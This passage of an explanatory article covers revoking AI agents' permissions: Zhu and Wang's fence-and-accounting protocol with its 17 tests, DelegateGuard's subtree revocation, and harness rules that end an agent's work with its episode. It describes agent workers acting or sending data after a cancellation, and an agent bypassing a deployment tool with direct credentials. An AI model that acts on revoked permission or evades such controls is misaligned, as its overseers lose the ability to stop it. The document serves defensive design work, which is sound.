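2. **Tracing.** The system identifies everything that relies on her permission, including tasks, tokens, queued messages, timers and reservations.
3. **The fences.** Every service that can carry out an action, such as the hotel's booking system, installs a fence. After that, it refuses any action that relies on the ended permission.
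4. **Accounting.** Each service reports what it accepted before its fence went up. The system also checks that every message one service sent has either reached another service, met a refusal or expired.
5. **The verdict.** A separate program checks all the evidence.

The cut doesn't stop the worker from confirming the rooms, because the worker isn't asking for any new permission. Only the hotel's fence can stop it. A fence is like SoundGate's check just before an action, but the protocol coordinates fences across several companies.

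Some time passes between the cut and each fence, and the hotel may accept a booking during that time. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt for the booking, so Ana would at least find out that she had 50 rooms.

The accounting stage deals with messages in transit. If one service reports that it has nothing waiting just before it sends a message, and another reports the same just before the message arrives, the reports can both be correct even though the message is still on its way.

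There are three possible verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every fence is in place, the system has accounted for everything, and Ana's old permission can't lead to any new action.
- *Not quiescent* means that the system has found something that can still act, or an action that it can't account for.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing, for instance because a service doesn't respond or has no fence.

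Waiting longer never turns either of the last two into the first. This rule is stricter than in most software, where a long silence often counts as success.

### The 17 tests and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases:

| Case | Number | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action goes through |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | The late action goes through; not quiescent |
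| Cut and fence | 2 | The fence blocks the action; quiescent |
| Cut and fence, with a restart or an outdated process | 2 | The fence blocks the action; quiescent |
| Work moves to a second user's permission | 1 | The work continues; quiescent |
| Two actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Both get receipts; quiescent |
| Unfinished task or message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Service that provides no evidence, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
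| Repeated or invalid requests | 4 | Exact repeats are harmless; the system rejects invalid requests |

The first three rows are the most informative. In all five cases, a worker process had scheduled the action before anyone tried to stop it, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action. The cases differed only in the method used to stop the action, so the fence must have caused the difference in outcome.

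All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A second program, written separately, confirmed every result and detected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the software works as specified, but little evidence of how the protocol would work in practice, because the tests used no outside services and the "actions" were entries in a local file.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a quiescent verdict is never wrong, given certain assumptions. The main ones are:

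- The system has a complete list of the services and channels that the agent's work could reach.
- Every action goes through a service with a working fence.
- The system records which permission each task or message relies on.
- Every message between services has a unique identity, so none can disappear or count twice.
- The ledger and the fences survive crashes.

These conditions are hard to meet for an agent with a shell and an internet connection. If Ana's agent had emailed the hotel instead, the protocol would need the hotel itself to enforce a fence. Widely used standards for agents offer only cooperative cancellation, so for now the verdict would probably often be indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict is still more useful than a message that the agent has stopped, because Ana can learn from it which service to call.

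Leases, which are permissions that expire after a set time, can supply some of the missing evidence. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as proof that a permission has ended if the clocks are reliable and the expiry also covers any work that came from it. A queue that deleted unread messages after an hour would have limited how long Ana had to worry.

### Revoking a whole subtree

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system for agents that share a single monitor. Each permission specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which data and operations it covers, where the data may go and how many further levels of delegation it allows. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones.

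Permissions form a tree. Revoking a permission also revokes everything below it, and the monitor checks the whole chain before each action. Tran-Truong and colleagues had delayed work in mind, since a worker may wake up and take a task from a queue after someone has cancelled the parent task.

In a test, five workers tried to send data after a cancellation. A fixed list of allowed destinations let all five through, because the destinations were still on the list. DelegateGuard blocked all five. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for secrets also blocked them, along with four of five legitimate messages.

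In another test, the researchers deliberately gave agents too much permission by adding an outside website to the allowed destinations. Of 45 attacks, 30 succeeded, but DelegateGuard blocked the 15 that relied on revoked permission. Revoking permission can therefore limit the damage even when an agent was given too much at the start.

The prototype has no expiry dates, though the researchers say developers could add them. Because delegated permissions can only get narrower, a child could then never have a later expiry date than its parent, which would solve the problem of fresh leases.

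Zhu and Wang object to subtree revocation in general because it can cut off shared workers and may miss a message that has already left the tree. The first objection is weaker against DelegateGuard, which revokes permissions and doesn't delete workers. A worker with separate permissions from Ana and Ben would keep Ben's if Ana's were revoked.

A single piece of work that both of them need is a harder case. Suppose Ana starts a nightly sales report and Ben begins to rely on it. DelegateGuard would end the report when Ana's permission ended. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the report could continue under Ben's permission if that permission was current and sufficient by itself. If the report needed permission from both of them, perhaps because it used data from both departments, it would have to stop.

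The second objection does apply. DelegateGuard controls only actions that go through its monitor. The monitor might approve Ana's message to the other company's queue an hour before she cancels, and it would then have no control over what the worker did with the message.

### Work that should last

The main objection to all these remedies is that people often want an agent's work to continue. A corrected login page is useless if it disappears when the episode ends, and Cursor users have lost hourly checks because the software shut down their background shell.

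The same objection came up when Smith proposed nurseries. In *Discussion*, a thread on Trio's forum, a reader mentioned the forum software Discourse, which records a user's visit after it has finished preparing the page. That task has to outlive the request that started it. Smith's design already lets a function start a task in a nursery that belongs to a longer-lived part of the program, such as the whole server, if its caller passes it that nursery. The task can then outlive the function but not the server, and anyone reading the code can see which functions can do this.

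An agent harness could work the same way. Everything would end with the episode by default, and anything that should last would need an owner, an expiry date and a record. The record would list what is running, where, which episode started it and how to stop it. For the auth.ts episode, the rules might look like this:

| What the agent starts | Default | What it needs to last longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
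| Test watcher | Ends with the episode | A user who wants to keep it open, and an end time that day |
| Nightly test run | The harness refuses to create it | The developer as owner, and an expiry date in 30 days |
| Subagent | The parent waits for it or stops it | An expiry date no later than the parent's |
| Corrected login code | The harness asks before deploying it | The web team as owner, and a date for review |

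The login code has a review date instead of an expiry date because shutting down a company's login page while its owner is on holiday would probably do more harm than leaving it up. A backup job is similar, so its owner should get several warnings before it ends. For most other things an agent starts, such as test servers and monitoring scripts, an unexpected stop does little harm and is easier to notice than a forgotten process, so it makes sense to end them by default.

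The harness could run the agent in a container and destroy the container after each episode. The agent could then create lasting work only through a tool that rejects any request without an owner and an expiry date. The harness would also need to set a maximum term, or an agent could satisfy the rule with an expiry date in 2099. The agent shouldn't have passwords that let it deploy code or call cloud services directly, because it could use them to bypass the tool.

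None of these remedies reverses what has already happened. Revoking a permission doesn't recall a sent email or erase copied data. A forced stop can add to the damage, for example by leaving half of a customer list in the old database and half in the new one.

Zhu and Wang exclude reversal from their protocol. If the hotel accepted Ana's booking before its fence went up, the booking stands, and cancelling it is a separate action that needs its own authorization. Ana's agent can't use the old permission to cancel the booking, because she has just ended that permission.
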